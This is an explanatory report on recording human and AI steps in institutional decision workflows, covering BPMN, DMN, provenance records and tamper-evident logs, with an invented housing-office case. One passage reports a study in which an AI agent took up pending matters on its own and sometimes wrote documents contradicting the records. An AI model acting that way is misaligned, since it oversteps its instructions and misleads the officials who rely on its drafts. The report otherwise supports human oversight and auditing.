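# Human and AI steps in institutional decisions, and when an AI recommendation may become binding

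## The parts of a decision workflow

Public bodies and companies use decision workflows to decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a place in a care home. A decision workflow is the ordered series of steps by which an institution turns a case into an outcome. For most of the twentieth century, people carried out nearly all of these steps. Now they share them with software and, in a growing number of offices, with AI systems that read documents, score applicants and draft the reasons for an outcome. This raises the practical questions of who or what did each step in a given case, when an AI system's proposal has in fact become the decision, and who may allow that to happen.

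### Four kinds of performer

The performer of a step is whoever or whatever carries it out. It may be a person, a software rule, an AI model or an AI agent. A software rule, such as an income limit, is logic that people wrote and that gives the same output for the same input. An AI model uses patterns in data to produce an output such as a risk score, a summary or a date of birth read off a scanned passport. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps itself to reach a goal, using tools such as a database search or an email account.

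These kinds of step are kept separate because they fail in different ways and different people can find the fault. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five classes. Its "hand-coded" class matches the software rule. Texas's TIERS, a platform that works out eligibility for public benefits, belongs there, and when such platforms failed, the usual cause was a wrongly coded rule. Three of the classes are AI models, which differ mainly in how far an expert can inspect them and in who trained them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a logistic regression, a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can interpret, which nobody can do with the weights of a large language model. The paper's example of the agentic class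 is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that began as hand-coded software and is gaining the ability to query state databases on a citizen's behalf.

A rule that everyone can read may still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months in a row. This may exclude women on maternity leave, even though no line of the code mentions sex.

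A product's name doesn't reliably show what kind of performer it is. Lepone (2026) reports in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* that the "Bus Pass AI Agent" at Worcestershire County Council in England checked nearly 7,500 uploaded documents in its first eight months. It flags wrong photographs, birth dates and proofs of address before a person makes the final decision. None of the tasks described requires the system to choose its own next step, so it is probably an AI model rather than an agent.

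Performing a step is also different from answering for it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI systems as part of a bureaucracy's structure. Only the bureaucracy's human members are moral agents, and they answer to elected officials. On that view, an entry that lists a model as the performer of a step is incomplete unless it also names the person or office under whose authority the model ran.

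### Recommendation, decision and effect

A recommendation proposes an outcome but changes nobody's position until someone or something acts on it. A binding decision changes a person's rights, duties or access, and it stands until someone changes or overturns it. An act such as sending a letter, making a payment or adding an entry to a register then puts the decision into effect. Few people confused these three steps in a paper office, where they were a memo, a signature and an envelope.

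Software makes recommendations and decisions easier to confuse. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, follow the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. By the early 1980s its computer proposed a decision on each application, and an officer accepted or rejected it. Officers were formally responsible, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and the agency sent the printout to the student. The same printout could have been a recommendation in 1985, when an officer still had to accept it, and a decision in 1987. The earlier arrangement is harder to classify, because the officer had the final say but did almost nothing.

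A decision's effects can also be separate from the decision itself. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe Dutch child benefit, where the amount changes automatically when a child turns 6 or 12 and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The Dutch tax assessment settles a person's tax and also fixes an official income figure, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for their own means tests. In the systems they studied, staff sometimes could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had since withdrawn and could only attach a note, so another agency's system may still use a decision that no longer has legal force.

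### A housing office with 1,000 applications a month

An invented case helps to keep these distinctions clear. A city housing office receives 1,000 applications a month for social housing. That volume is high but plausible. Cornwall Council's *Call to make the housing register fairer is backed by councillors* reports around 500 new applications and about 120 households housed each month, and a register that has grown from around 9,000 households in March 2020 to around 25,000. The invented office handles each application in seven steps.

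| Step | Performer | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant files a form with documents | Person | The application |
| 2. An AI model extracts facts from the documents | AI model | Pay, dates, household size |
| 3. A software rule checks income | Software rule | Within the limit, or over it |
| 4. An AI model scores urgency | AI model | A number from 0 to 100 |
| 5. An AI agent gathers missing records and drafts | AI agent | A recommendation with reasons |
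| 6. An officer approves or changes the draft | Person | The binding decision, at least on paper |
| 7. Software issues the letter | Software rule | The act that gives the decision effect |

Suppose the income limit is 3,000 a month. One applicant earns 2,600, and her latest payslip includes a one-off back payment of 700. At step 2 the model adds the two and records monthly pay of 3,300. The rule at step 3 correctly flags 3,300 as over the limit. The urgency score is 71, which is high. The agent obtains a missing letter from the landlord and drafts a clearly written refusal on income grounds. The officer reads the draft, sees that the figure is over the limit, and approves the refusal, which goes out that evening.

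The file reads "decided by officer". That is true of step 6 but leaves out steps 2 to 5, in which the office's software and AI systems produced everything the officer had in front of her. The mistake happened at step 2, and every later step worked as designed. Someone who looks into the refusal with only that file entry will start by asking why the officer got the income wrong, when she never worked it out. To catch the error, she would have had to open the payslip, and there is little time for that. Two officers who split 1,000 cases over 20 seven-hour working days have about 17 minutes for each case.

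The label "person" at step 1 may be only partly accurate, because members of the public now use AI to write to government too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand that such tools may have caused. Some German social courts blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. A housing office will often be unable to tell whether the applicant or a chatbot wrote the description of damp in the bedroom.

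Step 5 needs more scrutiny than its tidy output suggests. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested ten language models as agents in simulated public-service offices, each a folder of files such as budgets, staffing tables and procedures. When told to write a short summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the substantive records in only half of all runs. These rates are a poor guide to how a current system would perform, because an agent can minimally comply with that instruction by listing file names, and most of the models were small or already dated. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, is harder to dismiss. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, it took up a pending matter in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a document that contradicted the records. An officer who sees only the finished draft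 cannot tell those documents from the sound ones.

### From clerks to agents

The housing office combines methods that entered administration decades apart. Bovens and Zouridis call the oldest arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, after Michael Lipsky's term for front-line staff who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. The Dutch grant officials were a good example. They knew many of the students, rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

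The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officers' decisions. Automating one step then forced it to standardise the step before. A printed template requires fixed categories of decision, those categories require a standard method of assessment, and that method requires the same facts about everybody. The agency became what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, where staff work through a computer that assesses the case. After 1986 the staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, where no employee handles individual cases and the system designers make the choices that count.

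Those choices amount to policy. Somebody at the grant agency turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected that person's interpretation of the rules. Automation can also remove discretion. After the Netherlands moved speeding offences to cameras and fixed administrative penalties in 1990, a public prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine because a road sign had been missing.

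By the 2020 update, the system-level type handled a large share of Dutch administration. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decides about 90% of 11 million tax returns a year. Officials handle the rest, and for tax returns, software uses fraud-risk rules to select which ones they decide. Formal authority still rests with ministers and senior managers, and engineers and data analysts work under it as the clerks did.

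Some researchers dispute that discretion moved to the designers. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that operational staff in such agencies still interpret and choose, and that the technology conceals this. For instance, staff can influence an outcome through what they type in. If they are right, the entry "decided by computer" is as incomplete as "decided by officer", and in both cases the record should describe the steps in the decision.

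These Dutch accounts concern software rules, and the 2020 chapter explicitly excludes AI. Scoring models like Allegheny's changed the designer's role, because nobody writes the rule that turns a family's history into a score of 14. The designer chooses the data and the target, and the formula is derived from them. Agents are a larger change. Earlier automation took discretion away from frontline staff, as Kozachek and Srivastava point out, but an agent given a loose instruction exercises discretion itself, without a caseworker's professional norms or local knowledge. Rystrøm and colleagues add that with agents, responsibility tends to shift from single moments of decision to a continuing process. The housing agent, for example, partly settles the case before drafting anything when it follows up on the landlord's letter but not the payslip.

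In Bovens and Zouridis's scheme, the housing office would count as screen-level because people take some part in individual cases. That describes the organisation fairly but is little use to the refused applicant, who needs to know what happened at step 2.

### Why rules and records need each other

Bath and North East Somerset Council tells residents that a human approves any decision or communication involving AI before the council finalises it. This is a sensible rule about who may decide, but a resident who doubts that anyone approved her letter can't use it to check. She needs a step record, the stored entry that shows what happened in one step of one case, which performer did it, on what inputs and under whose authority.

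Councils lose this kind of information with or without AI. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Sheffield City Council (20 004 908)*, an investigator asked why the council had approved a woman's travel pass in earlier years but found her ineligible in 2020. The council could not retrieve her application from ten years before. It also could not retrieve her 2019 application, because it had changed its IT system and the old one did not store successful applications. The 2020 refusal may have been correct, but nobody could compare it with the earlier approvals because the basis for them was lost.

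Records also need rules. The housing office could log all seven steps to the second, and the log might show an officer approving 1,000 drafts out of 1,000 at four seconds each. That would be excellent evidence of what happened, but it would not show that she had done anything wrong without a rule on what an approval must involve or which cases may go through without one. Process notations can mark where the officer's step belongs on a diagram. Legal tests in Europe, the UK and the US depend on how real her involvement was or how much the machine's output influenced the result. Judging this requires knowing what she saw, how long she had and whether she could have chosen otherwise, none of which is recorded in an entry that reads "decided by officer".

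## Naming who or what performs each step

The housing office's seven-step table is an informal process model, which describes the workflow before any case goes through it. Organisations that draw formal models mostly use Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a flowchart language from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body. Workflow software can run a BPMN diagram directly, so a distinction missing from the diagram is likely to be missing from the software's records too. The current version, OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* 2.0.2 (2014), is older than today's language models and has no shape for an AI model or an AI agent.

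### What BPMN and DMN can express

A BPMN diagram shows tasks as rounded rectangles and their order as arrows. Diamond-shaped gateways split or join the path. A pool usually stands for an organisation, and lanes divide it into strips, often one for each role, department or system.

In *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0*, the 2011 text behind the current version, an icon in the corner of a task shows its type. A human figure marks a user task, which a person does with the help of software. (Flowable's vendor documentation, *User Task*, quotes nearly the same definition from version 2.0.2.) A hand marks a manual task, which a person does without any application, such as installing a telephone. The workflow software does not track when a manual task starts or ends. A service task calls a web service or an automated application, a script task runs code inside the workflow software, and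 a business rule task sends data to a rules engine and gets a result back.

An AI step fits the service type best, because an office usually reaches a language model through a web service. But the same icon would also cover a currency converter, so it doesn't identify a step as AI. The standard lets vendors add their own task types, though other vendors' software may not recognise them. Lanes don't solve the problem either, because whoever draws the diagram decides what they mean. BPMN allows a lane called "Drafting agent", but it also allows a lane called "Housing officer" containing only AI tasks.

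BPMN also uses the word performer, but more narrowly than this report does. It defines a performer as the resource that "will perform or will be responsible for" an activity, and its examples are an individual, a group, a role and an organisation, with no mention of software. The definition also merges doing a step with being responsible for it. If the field for step 6 contains the officer's name, a reader can't tell whether the officer performs the step or is responsible for it. According to another sentence in the standard, end-users "and/or applications" generally perform a task. An IBM employee questioned that wording in OMG's *Task description needs revisiting*, a still-open entry in the standard's issue tracker.

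A diagram may show the human figure even on a step that a software robot carries out. According to *User task*, documentation from the office automation company UiPath, one of the settings for a user task starts a robot's workflow.

Decision Model and Notation (DMN), also from OMG, describes the logic of a decision separately from the order of the steps. A BPMN business rule task can make its decision through a DMN model, according to Red Hat's *BPMN2 tasks in process designer*. For the income check at step 3, the DMN model would take monthly pay as input data and apply the limit of 3,000. The council's allocation policy would appear as a "knowledge source", DMN's element for the authorities, documents or policies that regulate a decision. The other main elements that Red Hat describes are decisions, reusable functions and decision services, and none of them represents a performer.

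The latest formal version of OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN, 2024) is 1.5, and OMG lists 1.6 as a beta. A DMN decision can use an external function to call a learned model stored in PMML, a file format for such models, which can make the model look like a rule. The box labelled "decision" may therefore rely on a table that a policy officer wrote or on a formula that a computer fitted to past cases.

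### An extension for agents

In *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2024), Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot first tried to draw a workflow of people and agents in standard BPMN. In their example, a user reports a software bug and a reviewing agent checks that the report is valid. Two coding agents then work separately on a fix, the reviewing agent picks one, and a human maintainer makes the final decision. Standard BPMN could give each of the five participants a lane, but it could not show that three of the lanes belonged to agents, or how reliable each agent was. They put the rule for choosing between the two fixes in a text note, which readers may interpret differently.

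Their extension adds four elements to BPMN, each a standard shape with an agent icon. An agentic lane gives the agent's role, either manager or worker, and a trust score from 0 to 100. An agentic task can have a trust score for its output and a letter for what they call reflection: "s" if the agent reviews its own work, "c" if another agent does, and "h" if a person gives the feedback.

Where work splits between agents, an agentic gateway shows whether they will vote, follow their roles, debate or compete. Where the paths rejoin, a second gateway shows how any disagreement is resolved into one result. A vote may be decided by majority, absolute majority or minority. Under role-based cooperation, a leader chooses the result or each agent contributes part of it. In a competition, the fastest or most complete answer wins. The fourth element, the agentic message flow, shows the same information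 when the agents are in different pools. In the bug example, the reviewing agent is the manager and the merge is "leader-driven".

This is much more precise than a text note, but it covers only how agents settle a disagreement. Only the selected fix goes on to the next activity, so the maintainer doesn't learn from the workflow that there was another. If one agent in a housing office drafted a refusal and another an acceptance, a leader-driven merge would give the officer a single refusal that looked uncontested. The office would have to add a separate path to show her both drafts.

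The trust score is the weakest part of the proposal. Ait and colleagues suggest that it could come from the underlying language model or the agent's set-up, but they give no method for measuring it. They also have no way yet to combine scores along a chain, and leave the problem of passing uncertainty from task to task for later work. Suppose a score meant the percentage of correct outputs, and steps 2, 4 and 5 of the housing workflow each scored 95. If their errors were independent, all three would be right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases, and about 143 of the 1,000 monthly applications would contain at least one AI error. Ait and colleagues also leave testing whether people understand the notation for later work.

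Here are steps 4 to 7 of the housing case in both versions.

| Step | Plain BPMN | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 4. AI model scores urgency | Service task | No exact fit; an agentic task with a trust score comes closest |
| 5. AI agent gathers records and drafts | Service task | Agentic task in an agentic lane, with role, trust score and reflection letter |
| 6. Officer approves or changes the draft | User task in the officer's lane | The same |
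| 7. Software issues the letter | Send task | The same |

Plain BPMN represents the urgency model and the drafting agent the same way as an ordinary database query. The extension shows that the officer receives an agent's draft, but it has no element for an AI model that only produces a score. Step 6 is identical in both versions, and neither shows whether the officer opened the payslip or approved the refusal after four seconds.

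### Performer or tool

Ait and colleagues give an AI agent its own lane in a process diagram, as they would an employee. Several 2026 papers in agentic business process management, a new research field, also treat agents as performers, but their definitions of an agent differ.

The manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent a "primary execution entity" that perceives, reasons and acts autonomously within a frame, the set of rules and goals that limits its choices. For example, a frame might forbid an agent from deleting a late assignment without telling the student, but let it choose whether to email the student or update the database first. People count as agents too. A tool is anything an agent uses to perceive, reason or act, and a language model can be one. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026)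 takes a similar view, describing software agents as having "controlled autonomy" and carrying out the process jointly with others.

On this definition, the model that gave the housing applicant 71 for urgency would probably be a tool, so a list of performers would leave it out. The manifesto also includes a category for software agents that run program code "without deliberation", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires reasoning. Calvanese and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a workable definition, and that practitioners may call any software that contains a language model an agent.

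Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, divide the work differently, although Dumas also co-wrote the manifesto. A human, a rule-based bot or an agentic AI may carry out an activity, and the main actor determines the label. If an employee registers an invoice and a machine fills in the data, the activity is manual. The urgency model again does not clearly fit any category, because nobody wrote its rules and it takes no action on its own. The label also depends on how the modeller divides the process into tasks. Step 6 is manual if it stands alone. The label is supposed to show whether the agent or the officer is the main actor, but if the office merges steps 5 and 6 into one task called "Decide application", somebody has to settle that before choosing the label.

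*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can be both performer and tool. Most of the team works for a vendor of modelling software. In their system, an "Agentic Task" is a step that a language-model agent carries out, and an "Agentic Participant" is an autonomous agent that other agents can also call as a tool. An agent can call this tool without being told whether it runs a single model call or a whole process that includes human tasks.

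This design is convenient for programmers but makes the file harder to understand later. The housing agent might call a tool named "confirm tenancy" that has a clerk telephone the landlord. If the entry read "agent used tool", a reader would not know that a person had done the work. The entry "decided by officer" hides work done by machines in the same way.

*A Formal Framework for Declarative Agentic AI in Business Process Analysis* (Azarijafari, Mich and Missikoff, 2026) defines an agent without specifying whether it is a person or a machine. The definition has fields for an identifier, a name, a label, a description and a set of skills. Each skill pairs the objects that trigger it with the objects it delivers. In the paper's pizza shop example, the agents include a client, an administrator and a cook. The shop could replace its administrator with a language model and keep the formal definition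 unchanged. That suits an analyst who hasn't yet decided whom to assign, but a step record needs an additional field showing whether the agent is a person or a machine.

Much of this dispute depends on which relationship is being described. The drafting agent is a tool in relation to the officer and a performer in relation to the model it calls. To explain a refusal, an office needs to list everything whose output contributed to it, whether it calls those things tools or performers. The choice of name also doesn't settle who answers for the result. Calvanese and colleagues list that as an open problem, and their candidates include the software developer, the organisation that set the frame and the model's provider.

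### Five steps that resist a single label

Suppose that the housing office nevertheless gives every step one label: person, software rule, AI model or AI agent.

One morning the drafting agent is out of service, so an officer asks a public chatbot for a refusal letter and pastes the text into the file. Step 6 is still a user task in BPMN, and Dumas and colleagues would still call it manual, because a person is the main actor. The label "person" is correct by both standards, even though an AI model that never saw the application wrote the reasons the applicant will read.

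The office also has a rule that sends an application to a senior officer if its urgency score is 62 or more. This fits the definition of a software rule, except that nobody chose the number 62. An analyst's software found it by fitting a threshold to last year's cases. If the software repeats the fit in June and gets 66, an application with a score of 64 no longer goes to the senior officer, although nobody has changed the policy. The term "software rule" accurately describes the comparison but omits where the number came from.

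At step 5, the agent might call the income rule again before it writes the draft. If it sends the figure 3,300, the rule correctly returns "over the limit". Neither "AI agent" nor "software rule" fully describes who or what performed this step, because the rule produced the answer but the agent decided which figure to send, and could have sent the 2,600 from the application form.

The number of words an officer changes in an agent's draft does not show whether she has overridden its recommendation. If she changes one sentence of a two-page draft to correct a street name, the decision and its reasons are still the agent's, but if she changes "we refuse your application" to "we accept your application", she has overridden the recommendation.

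Finally, an officer selects 50 drafts and approves them with one click. BPMN's "actual owner" attribute identifies the person who claimed a user task, so her name correctly goes into all 50 files. Reviewing the drafts at the 17 minutes per case that the office's staffing allows would have taken about 14 hours.

A single label fails in these cases because it combines the answers to several questions. It works better to record separately who or what produced the content, who or what checked it against the evidence, and who released it (let it take effect or pass to the next step).

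| Situation | Single label | Produced by | Checked by | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer pastes a chatbot's draft | Person | AI model | Officer, if she compared it with the file | Officer |
| Rule with a learned threshold | Software rule | Software rule, with a threshold from fitted data | Whoever tested the threshold | Manager who put the rule into use |
| Agent calls the income rule | AI agent | Agent chose the figure, rule gave the result | Nobody yet | Workflow software, which passes the draft to the officer |
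| Officer changes one sentence | Person | Agent, and officer for that sentence | Officer, for that sentence at least | Officer |
| 50 approvals in one click | Person | AI agent | Nobody, as far as the click shows | Officer |

The split also distinguishes arrangements that the research literature groups together. In what Dumas and colleagues call the human-assisted agent pattern, an agent does the main work and a person provides "oversight, verification, or final approval". In their example, a bank executive must review and approve an agent's investment recommendations before anyone acts on them. But verification and approval are different acts, and the pattern's name would still fit if the executive approved a recommendation without verifying anything.

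For the applicant with the back payment, the entry for the income figure would show that the extraction model produced it, nobody checked it, and the workflow software released it to the income rule. Anyone looking into her refusal would know to start with the payslip.

The extra fields need not take much staff time. Workflow software can fill in who produced and who released an output, because it routes the drafts and registers the clicks. Checking is harder to record. If the record is only a box to tick, an officer in a hurry will tick it without checking, and only logs of actual runs can show whether she opened the documents. The diagram can't force her to check either, but languages that enforce approvals are designed to do that.

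### Chatbots outside the process model

The pasted draft was easy to classify because the example included the officer's use of a chatbot. In a real office, she may not tell anyone she used one, and the process model will not change.

A BPMN task is the smallest unit in the diagram, so everything the officer does between opening step 6 and completing it appears as one rectangle, including a minute with a chatbot on her own phone. If a diagram only documents a process, the standard also allows extra activities between tasks by default, and the case still counts as a valid run of the model. Extra activities are disallowed by default when software executes the diagram, but the software cannot detect the use of a phone that isn't connected to it.

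A manual task is by definition one that a person does without any application, so the label is wrong if the person uses a chatbot. Workflow software doesn't track manual tasks, so nothing will reveal the error. Conformance checking, which Dumas and colleagues describe as comparing the logged behaviour with the model, doesn't help, because no event was logged.

This leaves the office dependent on what staff tell it. It could add a question to the form that closes step 6, asking whether the officer used any other AI tool on the case and for what. Officers who expect a reprimand have a reason to answer no, so the question is more likely to get honest answers where the office permits some uses and lists them. The office could also put an approved chatbot inside the case system, so that any drafts officers request there become a visible step with a known producer. Officers could still use their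 phones, but they would have one less reason to.

### When every step has an AI mark

A practical objection to marking AI steps is that staff will stop noticing an AI icon if it appears on nearly every task. That would happen if the office marked every task involving word processors that suggest the end of a sentence, mail filters that sort attachments or search tools that rank the documents in a file.

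Ait and colleagues used one agent icon with letters beside it to avoid needing a new shape for every concept. Even so, readers need a key to know that "v-ma" at a gateway means a majority vote and "v-mi" a minority one. The objection that the notation is hard to read deserves to be taken seriously until someone tests the notation on its intended readers.

It applies to the diagram much more than to the step record. People read a diagram to understand the whole workflow, which is harder when there are too many marks. Hardly anyone opens a step record until a case is in dispute, and then the detail is useful. The office could therefore record every AI output that enters the file, and put an icon on the diagram only where a different output could change the outcome or the reasons that the officer sees. Steps 2, 4 and 5 would get the icon, and the spelling checker that runs over the letter would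 not. Steps that look clerical need some care, because they can determine the result, as reading pay off a payslip did in the example.

Different readers may also need different diagrams. The IBM employee who questioned BPMN's definition of a task observed that modellers choose the level of detail that suits their audience. BPMN has a "public process", which includes only the activities that communicate with outsiders. The housing office's public process would show an application coming in, a letter going out, and perhaps a request for a missing document in between. It would leave out steps 3 and 4 and the drafting in step 5. An office that published this diagram would be following the standard, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about the use of AI.

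When AI systems do most of the steps, an office could reverse the convention and mark only the tasks in which a person must compare an output with the evidence. The housing workflow would then have no marks, because step 6 requires the officer to approve or change the draft but not to open any documents.

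## Recording what happened in each case

A refused applicant needs to know how the office handled her application. This requires records that the office's systems made while the case was in progress, because a process diagram shows only how the office intends to handle every application.

Most case systems already log who signed in, what they clicked and when. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, calls this an audit trail and contrasts it with a decision trail, which also records the evidence available, what the AI system did with it, and what the human reviewer saw. In its main example, hiring, a recruiter may make the final decision, but often bases it on a score and a summary that software produced. A log of the recruiter's click doesn't show what the summary left out.

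### What a step record holds

A step record that would let someone reconstruct the housing refusal needs eight kinds of information.

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Performer and version | Staff number, or the name and version of the rule, model or agent | Nobody can list the other cases that a faulty version handled |
| Inputs | The exact documents and data used | Nobody can compare the payslip with the figure taken from it |
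| Output | The figure, score, draft or decision, as first produced | A later edit overwrites the original |
| Time | Start and finish | Nobody can tell whether the approval came before the letter |
| Authority | The policy version and the delegated power relied on | An officer whose powers have lapsed looks like any other |
| What the reviewer saw | What the screen displayed and which documents she opened | Approving a summary looks the same as approving after reading the file |
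| Changes | The text before and after, with a reason | A reversed outcome looks like a corrected street name |
| Approval | Given, skipped or automatic | An expired timer looks like an officer's consent |

The last field needs three values because an empty field is ambiguous. "Given" means a named person approved the output. "Skipped" means the office's rules required an approval but the case went on without one, perhaps because staff bypassed the step during an outage. "Automatic" means software released the output under a rule that allows this, such as a setting that approves any draft left untouched for five days. In that case, the record should also name whoever chose the setting.

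The record of what the reviewer saw should show whether each document was on the screen, behind a link or missing. If the officer could have opened the payslip with one click but didn't, the office has a problem with its checking. If her screen had no link to it, whoever designed the screen is at fault.

### The PROV vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the payslip, the figure 3,300 or the draft refusal. An activity, such as the extraction or the approval, occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents in PROV include people, organisations and any running software,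 so the officer, the housing office and the income rule all qualify, as does an AI agent.

Relations connect the three types, and their names are in the past tense because they describe past events. An activity *used* one entity, and another entity *was generated by* the activity. The activity *was associated with* an agent, meaning the agent had a role in it and some responsibility for it. This relation can also name a plan, the set of steps the agent meant to follow. The plan may be a workflow file, so a record can point to the version of the process diagram in force that day.

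*Acted on behalf of* records delegation. The agent who delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV deliberately does not specify how much responsibility each one bears. A line stating that the extraction model acted on behalf of the housing office therefore records a claimed chain of authority, but does not establish whether the law allows that delegation.

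Using something also differs from deriving a result from it. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, Moreau and Missier would not normally call the painting a derivation of that paint. Likewise, the housing agent used the landlord's letter when it obtained it while preparing a refusal, but the refusal was based on income and didn't derive from the letter. PROV has no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever sets up the records has to choose one. A careless choice would make the letter look like a reason for the refusal.

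### One application, written out

Here are the seven records for the applicant with the back payment, with invented names, dates and version numbers.

| Step and time | Performer | Inputs | Output | Authority | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2 Nov, 19:42 | Applicant | Her own papers | Form stating pay of 2,600, with payslip | None needed | None needed |
| 2. 2 Nov, 19:43 | Extraction model 3.1 | Payslip | Monthly pay 3,300 | Head of housing's permission to use the model | Automatic |
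| 3. 2 Nov, 19:43 | Income rule 12 | Monthly pay 3,300 | Over the limit | Allocation policy, limit 3,000 | Automatic |
| 4. 2 Nov, 19:44 | Urgency model 2.4 | Form, household data | 71 | Head of housing's permission to use the model | Automatic |
| 5. 2 to 9 Nov | Drafting agent 1.8 | Results of steps 2 to 4, landlord's letter | Draft refusal, version 1 | Agent's instructions, version 7 | Automatic |
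| 6. 10 Nov, 16:10 | Officer 14 | Draft, version 1 | Refusal | Officer's delegated power | Given |
| 7. 10 Nov, 18:00 | Letter software 5.0 | Refusal | Letter to the applicant | Approval at step 6 | Relies on step 6 |

The record for step 6 doesn't fit in one row. Officer 14 opened the case at 16:10:05 and approved the draft at 16:10:45. Her screen showed the draft, the figure 3,300, the "over the limit" flag and the urgency score. The form and the payslip were behind links that she didn't open, and she changed nothing. An investigator with these entries would soon notice that the form gives 2,600, that the model's output gives 3,300, and that nobody compared them.

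PROV has a text notation that both people and programs can read. In a simplified form, steps 2 and 6 look like this:

```
used(extract, payslip)
wasGeneratedBy(pay_3300, extract)
wasAssociatedWith(extract, model_3_1)
actedOnBehalfOf(model_3_1, housing_office, extract)

used(approve, draft_1)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, approve)
wasAssociatedWith(approve, officer_14, approval_procedure)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer_14, housing_office, approve)
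```

The first line means that the extraction used the payslip, and the second means that it produced the pay figure. The third item in the seventh line is the plan, which here is the office's written procedure for approvals. No line connects the approval with the payslip, but this is evidence that the officer didn't look at the payslip only if the case system logs every document she opens.

The notation also cannot state that the form and the extracted figure disagree. *PROV* relations describe how things came about. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, finds that the standard cannot directly express whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, and proposes adding a relation for each. Someone has to compare the evidence with the claim to record either relation, and if another AI model does this, its verdict also needs a step record.

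### Adding prompts and model calls

Plain PROV can list a language model as a software agent, but it has no specific type for a prompt, a response or a model's settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these types. It treats an AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool run as an activity associated with that agent. A tool run may depend on one or more model invocations. Each invocation uses a prompt and a model, whose provider and settings are recorded, and generates a response attributed to the agent. The single row for step 5 would become separate entries for each search, model invocation and draft.

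Souza and colleagues designed this for science. Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings for the next one, another routine scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. With the records in a single graph, a researcher can trace a choice back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or find everything a faulty choice affected.

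The demonstration was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The paper has no figures on how often the records were complete or how much faster anyone found an error.

The housing office would benefit most from the forward search. If model 3.1 counted one applicant's back payment as regular pay, it probably did the same to others. The office could list every pay figure that version produced, pick out those from payslips with one-off payments, and find each refusal that used one, including refusals of people who never complained. To do this, the office would need to record version numbers from the start. Souza and colleagues' design can store them, but their first implementation stored only the agent's name and identifier. The design has no type for a human approval, so the office would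 have to define one using PROV's existing types.

### Tamper-evident logs

Anyone who can write to an ordinary database can also change a step record after a complaint arrives. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns text of any length into a short fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different result. In a chain, the hash for each record also covers the hash before it:

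h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

If a manager edits record 6 so that the officer's 40 seconds become 15 minutes, anyone who recomputes h(6) will get a value that doesn't match the stored one. The manager could replace h(6), but h(7) depends on it, so he would have to recompute h(7) and every later hash as well. A person who controls the whole log can do that in seconds. The office should therefore regularly send its latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as an outside timestamping service, so that a rewritten chain would not match the hash held there.

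*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that works this way. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record, which includes the hash of the record before that, so the effect is the same as in the formula. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard. It is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027, and according to its cover page, it may be cited only as "work in progress".

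The draft's most useful idea is a mandatory field showing whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log entry written after a letter has gone out can't prove that anything could have stopped the letter. For systems classed as high-risk under EU law, Sharif would require a record of the authorisation before an agent sends a message or changes a database, and a second record of the result. At step 7, the first record would have to exist before the letter went out.

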